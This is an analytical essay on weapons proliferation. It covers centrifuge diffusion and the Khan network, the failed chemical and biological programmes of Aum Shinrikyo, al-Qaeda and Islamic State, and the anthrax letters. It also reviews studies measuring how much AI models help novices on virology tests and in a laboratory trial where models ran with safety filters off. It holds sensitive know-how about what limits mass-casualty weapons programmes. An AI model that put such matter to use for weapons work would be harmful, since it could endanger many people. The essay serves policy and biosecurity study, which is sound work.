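In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery (2025) accepts that technology spreads but doubts that its spread has much effect by itself. He divides the process into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

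| Stage | What happens | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users get access to a technology | Export controls, cyber security, sabotage, monitoring, regulation |
| Adoption | They put it into production or wide use | Missing tacit knowledge, the technology's complexity, unsuitable organizations, too little money or expertise |
| Integration | They change their existing systems to make use of it | Complex systems, bad government, inability to make parts at home, weak motivation |
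| Stabilization | Other countries act to contain or reverse the effects | Norms, confidence-building, clear separation of civilian from military uses, arms control |

(In the last row, the right-hand column lists what limits the effects of the spread.)

A country may get a machine and still be unable to run it. Blueprints seldom include the designer's reasons for choosing one material over another, and following them may require a supplier or a kind of engineer that the new owner does not have. Even a working machine may be of little use to a programme organized around a different process. A government that is only mildly interested in the bomb may also never build one. Montgomery gives this as the reason Japan, Switzerland and Australia got no further than exploring the idea.

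Other governments' reactions add to these difficulties. Montgomery borrows the term "quasi-homeostasis" from the political scientist Robert Jervis for a system in which participants' responses to each other often dampen change. When a new route to the bomb appears, governments add new controls, so the balance shifts less than it would from the technology alone. For example, governments tightened nuclear export rules after discovering Iraq's secret programme, and again after exposing a Pakistani smuggling network.

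The centrifuge had provoked such a reaction long before. Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* records that in 1954 Washington opposed Brazil's attempt to buy West German centrifuges, and that in 1960 the United States and its allies agreed to keep the technology secret. By then Brazil had already bought several of the machines. Secrecy did not stop the later programmes in Kemp's survey either, though it may have delayed some of them.

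### The Khan network

In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium, and stole plans for its centrifuges. He used them to build up Pakistan's enrichment programme and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery uses Khan's supply network as his test case because, if spreading a sensitive technology ever speeds proliferation, it should have done so here.

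Kemp argues that the centrifuge plans Khan stole slowed Pakistan down. Urenco had already abandoned the design before Khan stole it, and his copy was incomplete and inaccurate. Pakistan had been working on a simpler centrifuge, and switching to the stolen design meant changing all its enrichment plans. Pakistani industry could not make the parts, so the programme had to buy them abroad. Pakistan took six years to complete its design, by Kemp's estimate, while countries that developed simpler machines at home took two years on average.

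Khan's customers inherited the same problems. Iran recognized that its first centrifuge was poor but could not test a new design until 2009. Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale plant and made almost no progress. The political scientist Hymans writes in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that when inspectors came to take the equipment away, they found much of it still in its packing crates.

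The network also made its customers easier to detect. Because they used the same parts, intelligence agencies that learned to recognize one country's orders could recognize the others'. By 2000 the United States and Britain knew that Khan was supplying Libya. They followed one set of parts from the factory to a ship, the BBC China, which they intercepted in 2003. Knowledge of the machines also helped saboteurs attack Iran's centrifuges, most famously with the computer virus Stuxnet. Montgomery judges that the centrifuge's spread was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation.

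That goes too far. Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear arsenals, and Iran had built up a large stock of highly enriched uranium by 2025. Of the four countries that used Khan's designs, only Libya ended up with neither. Montgomery points out that North Korea's first test used a plutonium bomb, so Khan did not bring it forward, but he accepts that the centrifuges have added to the country's arsenal. North Korea chose a better design than Iran and Libya did, and moved quickly to make the parts at home.

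His case is stronger on whether these countries would have got at least as far without Khan. Pakistan might have saved four years by keeping to its simpler machine. But the two-year average comes from countries that managed to build one, and Pakistan might have been slower. An earlier paper, *Double or Nothing?* (Montgomery 2020), gives another example. Soviet help led China to switch its first bomb from plutonium to uranium, but China could probably have tested a plutonium bomb of its own at about the same time.

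Kemp's comparison of six years with two also supports his own argument. It suggests that the quickest way to get a centrifuge was to develop a simple one at home, and export controls do least to prevent that approach. Most of the warnings in Khan's case came from foreign purchases, so other governments would have fewer clues about a state that made its own machines. Although the network is good evidence that buying nuclear technology is a poor substitute for competence, it is therefore weak evidence that outsiders could stop a competent state.

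### Why later programmes did worse

Hymans found in 2013 that recent nuclear programmes had been slower and less successful than early ones, the opposite of what we would expect if general progress were the main influence. He counted 17 projects in which the country's leaders had firmly committed to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and they took about 17 years.

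The difference is unlikely to be an accident. If the date had no effect, the chance that all seven early projects would be among the ten successes would be about one in 160. But other things that changed over time might explain the difference, and Hymans considers several. He doubts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the main cause, because inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown had begun long before. Lack of money does not explain it either, because the states that failed had higher average incomes at the start of their projects than those that succeeded.

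Hymans blames bad management. The early projects mostly let scientists and engineers run their own work. Many later ones belonged to governments in which a single ruler could overrule the experts, promote flatterers and set rival teams against each other. Iraq spent about a billion dollars, some 50 times Kemp's price for a small centrifuge plant, over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. In Yugoslavia, President Tito ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but many had trained in the West and left for better careers there. President Perón of Argentina trusted an Austrian physicist who said he had achieved controlled nuclear fusion but had misread his own experiment.

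China is the awkward case for Hymans's theory, since it was poor, isolated and under Mao's arbitrary rule, yet tested a bomb nine years after starting. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its experts from politics. This fits his theory, but it also shows that one good manager can rescue a programme the theory would expect to fail, so nobody can count on bad management to stop the next one.

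Hymans's findings do not refute Kemp's, because they cover different groups of countries. Many countries in Kemp's survey wanted fuel for power stations, while those on Hymans's list wanted bombs, and most of the well-run ones had them by 1970. Suppose a well-run state once needed five years to build a bomb and a badly run one needed 15, and progress cut these times to four and 12. If all the early projects were in well-run states and all the later ones in badly run states, the average would rise from five years to 12, even though the work had become easier for everybody.

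Kemp accepts that running a research programme is still hard, and that Libya and possibly Iraq failed for that reason. So nuclear ambition and competence have tended to occur in different states since 1970, much as Amodei thinks the motive and skill for mass murder rarely occur in one person. Among states, this separation is not a dependable safeguard. South Korea had a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, and its industry is far stronger now. If it decided to seek the bomb again, Hymans's average of 17 years would be a bad forecast of how long it would take.

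### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Another reason for delay is that nuclear engineers learn much of their craft by doing it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, this tacit knowledge would die with them. Nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented in an important but qualified sense, because anyone who wanted a bomb later would have to repeat much of the original work.

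Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence includes how slowly other countries copied the American bomb. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb the United States was about to test. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Producing the plutonium caused much of the Soviet delay, so missing know-how was not the only cause. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, Mackenzie and Spinardi add that the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers left, who insisted that computer programs could not replace their judgement.

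An American experiment suggests that a first design needs less experience than this. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only published information. They produced a credible design in three years, according to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* (2025). They did not have to build the weapon or make the fissile material, which is where most real programmes have struggled. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

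Uninvention would weaken the premise that nobody can undo progress, but only for knowledge specific to weapons. Countries would go on improving their machine tools, computers and engineering schools, which would help anyone who wanted to start again. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of skill as one part of a larger "unmaking" that would also dismantle the materials and institutions behind the weapons. Unmaking is more plausible than forgetting alone, but it is a way to make disarmament last once governments have chosen it, and the nuclear powers have shown no sign of choosing it.

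### 3D printers, AI and satellites

A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital file, and files are easier to copy and smuggle than machine parts. Montgomery thinks printers could make some components of the equipment that produces fissile material, and might help a country get round sanctions. But large parts are difficult to print, much of the work before and after printing is still manual, and engineers know less about how printed parts will behave. He found no evidence that printing had yet increased the risk of proliferation. Countries that already have advanced weapons stand to gain most from printing, because they have the skilled staff.

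Making and running printed centrifuges would also leave traces. Some of the special metal powders used in printing are already export-controlled, and orders for them could alert intelligence agencies, as orders for centrifuge parts once did. A hall of printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as a hall of conventional ones, and heat probably helped analysts find North Korea's secret enrichment plant at Kangson.

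AI could speed up the design of centrifuge parts and help analysts find where they are being made. Montgomery reports mixed results on detection. In one pilot, published in 2021, a machine-learning system that read news articles failed to spot known proliferation risks. AI has improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to what today's systems could do for either side. An AI system that was good at diagnosing engineering faults might make up for some missing experience, which is one of the main barriers in Montgomery's account, but it would not stop a dictator from overruling his engineers.

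Commercial satellite images have more clearly helped inspectors and amateurs. Analysts outside government have used them to find North Korean launch sites and new Chinese missile fields in the Gobi desert. But these sites are much bigger than a centrifuge plant the size of a cafeteria, and governments learn from published discoveries which buildings attract attention.

New technology may even make the bomb less attractive. Panda (2021), a nuclear policy analyst, suggests that advances in defence could make a small new arsenal harder to protect from attack. A country that expects to lose its first few weapons in a surprise strike has less reason to build them.

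Montgomery recommends export controls on the most capable printers and help for countries with weak controls. But he warns that a ban can draw attention to a machine's value, while a sale can make the buyer dependent on the seller and let the seller monitor what happens to the machine. This is a sensible reason to decide on each machine separately.

### What Kemp and Montgomery agree on

Kemp and Montgomery both think that whether a state builds the bomb depends heavily on its motives and the competence of its institutions, not only on having the technology. Both would keep some controls, but they disagree about how much protection is left once a well-run state wants nuclear weapons. Kemp thinks there is very little, so the world depends on few such states wanting them. Montgomery expects other governments to respond and keep the overall change small.

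The slow growth in the number of nuclear states doesn't show whether Kemp or Montgomery is right, because few well-run states have tried to build nuclear weapons since 1970. Kemp is more convincing about capability, since so many countries have built centrifuges, but Montgomery has shown that capability turns into weapons slowly and often not at all. If several American allies lost faith in American protection at once, that would be a much harder test of quasi-homeostasis than Libya was.

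### Small groups

A rich cult or terrorist organization seems able to afford a few dozen staff and $20 million. Union Carbide's team was even smaller, but its members were professionals at a company with long experience of enrichment, and they had no need to hide from the police. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, says that to build a bomb a nation needs physicists, fissile material and institutions able to manage a large construction project. Hymans calls the idea that terrorists could build a bomb by themselves "a fantasy", because states fail so often and a group without a state should do worse.

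Discovery is also a much greater danger for a group than for a state. North Korea continued its program after other governments discovered it, but a group working in a country it doesn't control would face arrest. If, to use invented figures, the group had a 30 percent chance of being discovered each year, it would have about a 17 percent chance of finishing a five-year project undiscovered and about a 3 percent chance of finishing a ten-year one. A slow, clumsy project that a state could still complete may therefore be hopeless for a group.

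Kemp's finding therefore does not apply to groups that would have to enrich their own uranium. It matters to them indirectly, because every state that enriches uranium to weapons grade creates another stock that somebody might steal or sell. The Livermore experiment also suggests that designing a weapon on paper is much easier than getting the material for one. Keeping nuclear weapons from small groups still depends mainly on how well states guard what they have already made.

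## Who would use such weapons, and why past attempts fell short

A group that cannot get fissile material may turn to chemical or biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought land in Australia to look for uranium, but it put its serious efforts into biological agents and sarin. Few groups or individuals have tried to kill on a large scale with such weapons, so most of the evidence about who is willing to do so comes from a handful of cases.

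| Case | Apparent aim | Resources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995 | To hasten an apocalypse | About 10,000 members in Japan and millions of dollars | Biological attacks: no known human victims. Sarin: 20 dead, thousands ill |
| Al-Qaeda, up to 2001 | Mass casualties in the United States | Support from its top leaders, but few qualified staff | No weapon |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Probably to revive a vaccine programme | One expert with a government laboratory, according to the FBI | 5 dead, 17 ill |
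| Islamic State, 2015–2017 | Battlefield use of mustard gas | A large city and a substantial income | No reported deaths from the gas |

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces the last change to 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. By then members had murdered a follower who wanted to leave, a lawyer, and the lawyer's wife and baby son. About a dozen people at the top carried out most of the crimes. Many of the ordinary members who staffed the weapons plants probably didn't know what they were making.

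Much of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. The Japanese police had concentrated on the chemical weapons because those had hurt people. In 1990 cult members released what they hoped was botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice. Anthrax attacks in 1993 also had no known human victims.

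Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Even with one, it would probably have failed at a later stage or infected its own members. The head of the biological work had trained with viruses, not bacteria. According to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), leaders also exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara. The police were remarkably lax, yet the cult was so afraid of raids that it shelved its weapons programmes several times.

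The chemical programme did better because, according to Danzig, a trained chemist can rely on written procedures, while growing bacteria takes a feel that comes only with practice. The cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the number of injured in Tokyo above 5,500. Transformer counts only about 50 severe injuries, but says a better-executed attack could have killed hundreds or even thousands. Asahara had hoped to start a war between Japan and the United States, as the arms-control scholar Leitenberg (2018) notes in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*.

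Aum is the clearest example of a large, rich group that wanted mass killing for its own sake. Yet despite its scientific resources, it killed fewer people than many single large conventional bombs have.

### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

In 1998 Osama bin Laden said that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's work on the question after the attacks of September 2001, writes in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that al-Qaeda's leaders wanted a nuclear bomb or a large-scale biological weapon and left crude poisons to local cells. Bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, ran the anthrax project himself. When one cell planned a cyanide attack on the New York subway, Zawahiri called it off for "something better".

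Mowatt-Larssen calls al-Qaeda's anthrax project sophisticated, but Leitenberg, who draws on declassified documents, calls it only mildly serious and badly run. The man in charge had a bachelor's degree and had tested blood and urine as an army medical technician. Al-Qaeda also paid a Pakistani microbiologist to obtain equipment and a dangerous strain, but he failed. Leitenberg is more convincing on the group's abilities and Mowatt-Larssen on its intentions. Their accounts are compatible, because leaders who badly want a weapon can still choose the wrong person to make it.

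In June 2003 the US government warned of a high probability that al-Qaeda would attack with a weapon of mass destruction within two years. No such attack came. Mowatt-Larssen suggests that the American response to the September 2001 attacks had wrecked the organization, that its leaders would not settle for a small attack, or that some of their threats were bluster. If the leaders were holding out for a spectacular attack, they passed up smaller ones they could have managed.

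In 2015 Islamic State made mustard gas, which Leitenberg calls the first success of this kind by a non-state group since Aum's sarin about 22 years earlier. Islamic State controlled Mosul, which made it more like a small state than a terrorist cell, and its staff could work openly. Even so, it produced little gas, and the quality was poor. Private analysts counted 76 alleged chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria up to October 2017, 17 of them with mustard gas, but Leitenberg thinks these figures may be much too high.

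### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax to American news organizations and two senators. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and two mail centres closed for more than two years, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army biodefence institute, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

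No court ever tested the case. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) explains that a scientific committee found the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee also disputed the FBI's claim that only Ivins had the necessary knowledge, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011), but took no position on his guilt. A separate panel of psychiatric and forensic experts reviewed his records and concluded that he had "the motivation and the means", the Arizona Daily Star reported.

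The Department of Justice's proposed motive, saving a vaccine programme, is an odd one for a mass killer. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for over 20 years, and by the summer of 2001 the programme was close to failing. Regulators approved the vaccine within months of the letters. The letters to the media told recipients to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender wanted alarm more than deaths. However, the letters to the senators gave no such advice and said "you die now".

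If the FBI is right, a trusted insider who was probably not trying to kill on a huge scale carried out the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. The case would then be weak evidence that skilled people want mass killing, but good evidence that someone with a career in biodefence can commit murder.

### Two explanations for the rarity of attacks

One explanation, which Amodei gives for individuals, is that people with the motive seldom have the skill. This also fits groups such as Aum and al-Qaeda, which had the motive but gave the work to people who could not do it. Hiring skilled help is difficult too. Leitenberg describes an Iraqi insurgent network that recruited two chemists in turn, starting in late 2003, but neither could produce the weapons it wanted.

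The other explanation is that mass killing by disease rarely serves anyone's aims. A movement that wants territory or recognition needs supporters and somebody to negotiate with, and an epidemic could kill both. Leitenberg expects Hezbollah and Hamas to avoid such weapons, although both are well organized. He also knows of no case in which people or materials from a national biological programme reached a terrorist group, even from the Soviet programme, whose scientists had strong financial reasons to look for buyers in the 1990s. Chemical weapons are a partial exception. A Russian general supplied ingredients for sarin to the Syrian government, and a chemist passed nerve agent to a gang that wanted to murder a businessman, though neither recipient was planning to destroy a society.

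These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens as skill spreads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80,000 of the world's eight billion people would commit mass murder by disease if they could, that one person in 100,000 has the skill, and that the two traits are unrelated. Then about one person in the world has both. If the skill spreads to one person in 100, the number rises to 800. This is the danger if the first explanation is right, because skill is what would-be attackers lack and technological progress makes it more common.

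The second explanation is that almost no one has a reason to attack, and progress in biology doesn't change that. Almost everyone who gains the skill has no use for it. If only eight people in the world are willing to attack and one person in 100 has the skill, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.08. If everyone had the skill, that number would rise to eight, which is far too many for a weapon that could devastate civilization. The second explanation is therefore fully reassuring only if the share of people willing to attack is practically zero.

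The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports University of Cambridge research from July 2026 showing that militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, used several AI tools, including to design explosive devices. This fits the second explanation, since the group used better tools for its usual kind of violence. But it is only a hint, because AI companies try to block dangerous biological requests.

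The second explanation works well for organizations with political goals. It fails for Aum, because a plague would have served its aims, and for individuals who want to die and take others with them. Motive also depends partly on skill. After repeated failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. A weapon that plainly worked would have encouraged him, and might encourage people who have never considered one. So the spread of skill could increase the number of people willing to use such weapons as well as the number able to.

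### What weapons scientists had to learn

The first explanation depends on the skill being scarce. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that it is, and that biological weapons require long, expensive programmes that rarely achieve what their sponsors expected. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet programmes.

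In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes how long it took scientists to learn weapons work. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new institute called Vector with some of its best virologists. They needed about five years to learn the work, even with experienced weapons scientists to teach them. The Americans, who had started with nobody to teach them, told her it took about two decades before they felt they knew their agents well enough. Experience with one agent helps little with another, so a group that switches agents after a failure, as Aum did, mostly has to start again.

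One Russian scientist told her at first that terrorists could easily make an anthrax weapon. She asked him to go through the stages, and at each one he thought of something else they would have to know. By the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists did the same. Their revised judgments are probably more accurate, although almost any job sounds harder once an expert lists the steps.

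Organization matters as much as skill in her account. According to the introduction to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of her book, she found that rigid planning and secrecy led Soviet staff to follow "correct" procedures and sometimes to fake results, while the American programme suffered from poor coordination and repeated reorganizations. In an earlier article, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found similar problems in South Africa's programme and in Aum, made worse by secrecy that kept people from teaching each other. Olvera also points out that a hidden laboratory cannot call a repair technician when a machine breaks.

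Kathleen Vogel, her closest collaborator, applied the same idea to intelligence work in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). Vogel argued that American threat assessments had concentrated on materials and equipment and neglected the people who would have to use them. She studied the laboratory that first made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and found that success had depended on craft skills that the laboratory's paper did not convey.

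These findings come from programmes with military standards. An army wants a weapon that it can store and whose effects it can predict, but a terrorist might accept much less, so five years and two decades probably overstate the time a group would need. But a group would have no teachers like Vector's. The Soviet programme also shows that the barrier is not absolute, since it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax despite its faked results.

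### Estimating how many people are willing

Bostrom guesses that the apocalyptic residual is more than one person in a million, based on the size and variety of the world's population. But the size of the population does not help establish how small the share is, and if the share were one in 100 billion, there would probably be no such people.

Mass murder-suicides offer some data on how often people who are able to kill many others do so. Airline pilots are a useful group because each can kill hundreds of people at any time. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his aircraft, killing himself and 149 others. Pilots have done this between two and about six times with passengers on board in the past 30 years, depending on how many disputed cases one counts. Assuming an average of 200,000 airline pilots, which is a rough guess, those 30 years amount to six million pilot-years,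 and the rate is between one in three million and one in a million per pilot per year.

This looks close to Bostrom's figure, but the agreement means little, because the pilot rate needs several corrections and nobody knows how large they should be. Airlines screen their pilots and usually put two in the cockpit, so the rate among people in general could be higher. But building a weapon takes months or years, rather than the minutes it takes to crash a plane, and many suicidal impulses pass in that time. Most of these pilots also seem to have wanted to die without caring who died with them, and wanting to kill millions of strangers is surely rarer.

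Apocalyptic groups are no easier to count. Most wait for the end of the world and don't try to cause it, and some that turned violent, such as the Peoples Temple at Jonestown in 1978, mainly killed their own members. Nobody has a full list of such groups to compare with Aum, which attacked Tokyo. A list would also go out of date, since Aum went from trying to avert the apocalypse to trying to hasten it in about five years. Even within Aum the share is hard to define, because the dozen people involved were only about 0.1 percent of 10,000 members but had the labour and money of all the others.

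The anthrax letters show that the estimated proportion of scientists who become attackers depends on which scientists are counted. One expert gave the FBI a list of about a dozen researchers who might have had the skill to make the material, so one attacker would be roughly one in 12. Among the 250,000 or so people who have earned American doctorates in biology and biomedicine over the past 25 years, he would be one in 250,000. Looking for people like Ivins would not help identify attackers, because no member of the panel that studied his records believes a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

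The absence of attacks at least sets an upper limit on how often people capable of one will try. As far as anyone knows, no trained biologist has released a contagious disease to kill large numbers of people in the past 25 years. Suppose 100,000 people could have done so throughout that time, for a total of 2.5 million person-years. If each had a yearly chance p of trying, the chance of seeing no attempts would be (1 − p)^2,500,000. This falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 1.2 in a million, so higher values are unlikely. The true rate could be close to zero, but if ten million people gained the same ability, a rate just under the limit would mean about 12 attempts a year.

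### A lasting barrier or a temporary one

After 2001 several prominent people predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. Leitenberg notes that they were wrong, and in 2018 he judged the threat from terrorist groups very low. He argues that Aum and al-Qaeda failed with biological weapons because neither had a dangerous strain or competent staff. This is a convincing account of the past, but a future group could have both.

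Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches at George Mason University, expects the barrier to last because new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve, according to the university's page about her podcast interview (2024). This is often true when a tool is new, but less so later. Many people use computers without being programmers, for example. Eden asks the more useful question of which hands-on skills a new method still requires and which it makes unnecessary. The answer can differ from one tool to the next.

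Some causes of Aum's failure had little to do with technology. Better laboratory tools would not have stopped Asahara's lieutenants from exaggerating their progress or made the cult less afraid of the police. Removing a single obstacle would not have been enough either, because others remained. But general technological progress can lower several obstacles at once, and in that case the number Aum faced is less reassuring.

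Bleek also blames Aum's failure about equally on its clumsiness and the difficulty of the task, and thinks later groups may be less inept. The cult kept trying for years after its first attempt failed and eventually killed people with a chemical weapon instead. Danzig and his co-authors, quoted in CNAS (2011), compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless but some are loaded. The comparison is fair for chemical weapons. But no terrorist group has yet carried out a deadly biological attack, and nobody knows how many attempts would succeed.

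Technological progress may matter more to a lone attacker than to a cult. Someone working alone has no flatterers to mislead him or colleagues to inform on him, but he has to supply every skill himself. A tool that could provide the skills he lacks would remove his main handicap. Ivins, if he was guilty, did not need such a tool, because he had two decades of experience and a government laboratory.

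## What biotechnology and AI have changed so far

The tools of biology have become much cheaper since Aum Shinrikyo failed to use them. Reading one person's DNA cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The price halved every 14 months on average, faster than Moore's law, though most of the fall came in the few years after 2007, as laboratories adopted a new kind of sequencing machine. The price of making DNA to order has fallen more slowly, from roughly $10 per letter of genetic code around 2000 to less than 10 cents by the late 2010s.

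Hanson had asked for a data series on the damage small groups can do. These prices are the nearest thing biology has to one, but they measure the cost of materials rather than damage. They also exclude the skilled labour needed to turn DNA into a working virus.

Specialists have used cheaper synthetic DNA to build viruses from scratch. In 2002 a team at Stony Brook, New York, reported making poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without a natural sample. In 2018 virologists at the University of Alberta published the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may be extinct in nature. Its genome is about 28 times as long as poliovirus's. The horsepox work worried biosecurity experts because only two laboratories officially keep smallpox, and guarding samples protects people less once somebody can build such a virus without one.

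More recently, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, used AI to compose whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Their models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The team tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 killed their target bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Bacteriophages cannot infect people, and the ones in this experiment have some of the smallest and best-studied genomes in nature.

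Leading laboratories did all of this work, and Vogel found that the poliovirus team had relied on craft skills that its paper did not convey. The argument that containment must fail depends on how many others can do the same work, and how soon.

### Novices with AI on written tests

Uplift is how much better people can do something with a tool than without it. Until 2025 most of the evidence about uplift from AI came from written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit, developed it to test practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* in the Hindustan Times. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 beat 94 percent of the experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a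 group that evaluates AI models.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI could give this ability to people with little or no experience of complex biology. Among 57 participants, the study compared those who could use several AI models with those who had only the internet.

| Who took the test | Virology Capabilities Test | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
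|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% | 10% |
| Experts with the internet | 22% | 31% |
| Novices with AI | 28% | 41% |
| AI alone | 55–61% (2026 models) | 41% (average of the models tested) |

On these questions, a person must pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. Random guessing would succeed about 6 percent of the time with four statements and 0.1 percent with ten. Novices with only the internet therefore did little better than guessing, while novices with AI did better than the experts.

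Across all eight sets of tasks, AI raised the novices' success rate from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the success rate increased by a factor of about 3.4. AI users did worse on only one set of tasks, scoring 53 percent compared with 58 percent for those without AI. The researchers had given every participant the most important scientific paper for that set, so much of AI's usual benefit may come from finding the right source.

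The comparison with experts is less reliable than the comparison between novices. Only ten people, none with a science background, took the written tests, though each answered many questions. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Still, a gap between 5 and 28 percent is too large for these limitations to explain.

Novices using AI often scored lower than the AI models alone, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A novice can copy the answer on a written test, but someone still has to do the work in a laboratory.

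### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI in a real laboratory, a randomized trial. Most of the team works at Active Site, another Massachusetts nonprofit. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were brief.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025 the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants received safety training and a set of goals, but had to work out how to reach the goals without teachers or written procedures. The tasks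 modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

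| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five without it. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

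There were signs of a modest benefit at intermediate stages. AI users succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of them succeeded than participants without AI. This lead is weaker evidence than it appears, because the steps follow one another and a few strong participants can put their group ahead on many steps at once. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

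Keeping cells alive is a standard example of tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices in the internet-only group did it without AI or a teacher. Five of them finished all the core tasks within 156 hours of laboratory time. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that nobody should dismiss the fact that any novices succeeded.

These novices were still a long way from making a weapon. They didn't have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory or hide, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. No study has examined whether AI helps produce an agent on a large scale. Researchers can hardly test that directly, because making parts of a biological weapon for the test would probably break the Biological Weapons Convention.

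### What nine finishers can rule out

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Five people in the internet group finished. By the test that Hong and colleagues used, the AI group would have needed 13 finishers, or 2.6 times the internet group's success rate, for a statistically significant advantage. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

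The raw result is compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Mid-2025 models are therefore very unlikely to give novices an enormous uplift, such as tenfold. A doubling is still compatible with the result, and it would matter if many people were trying.

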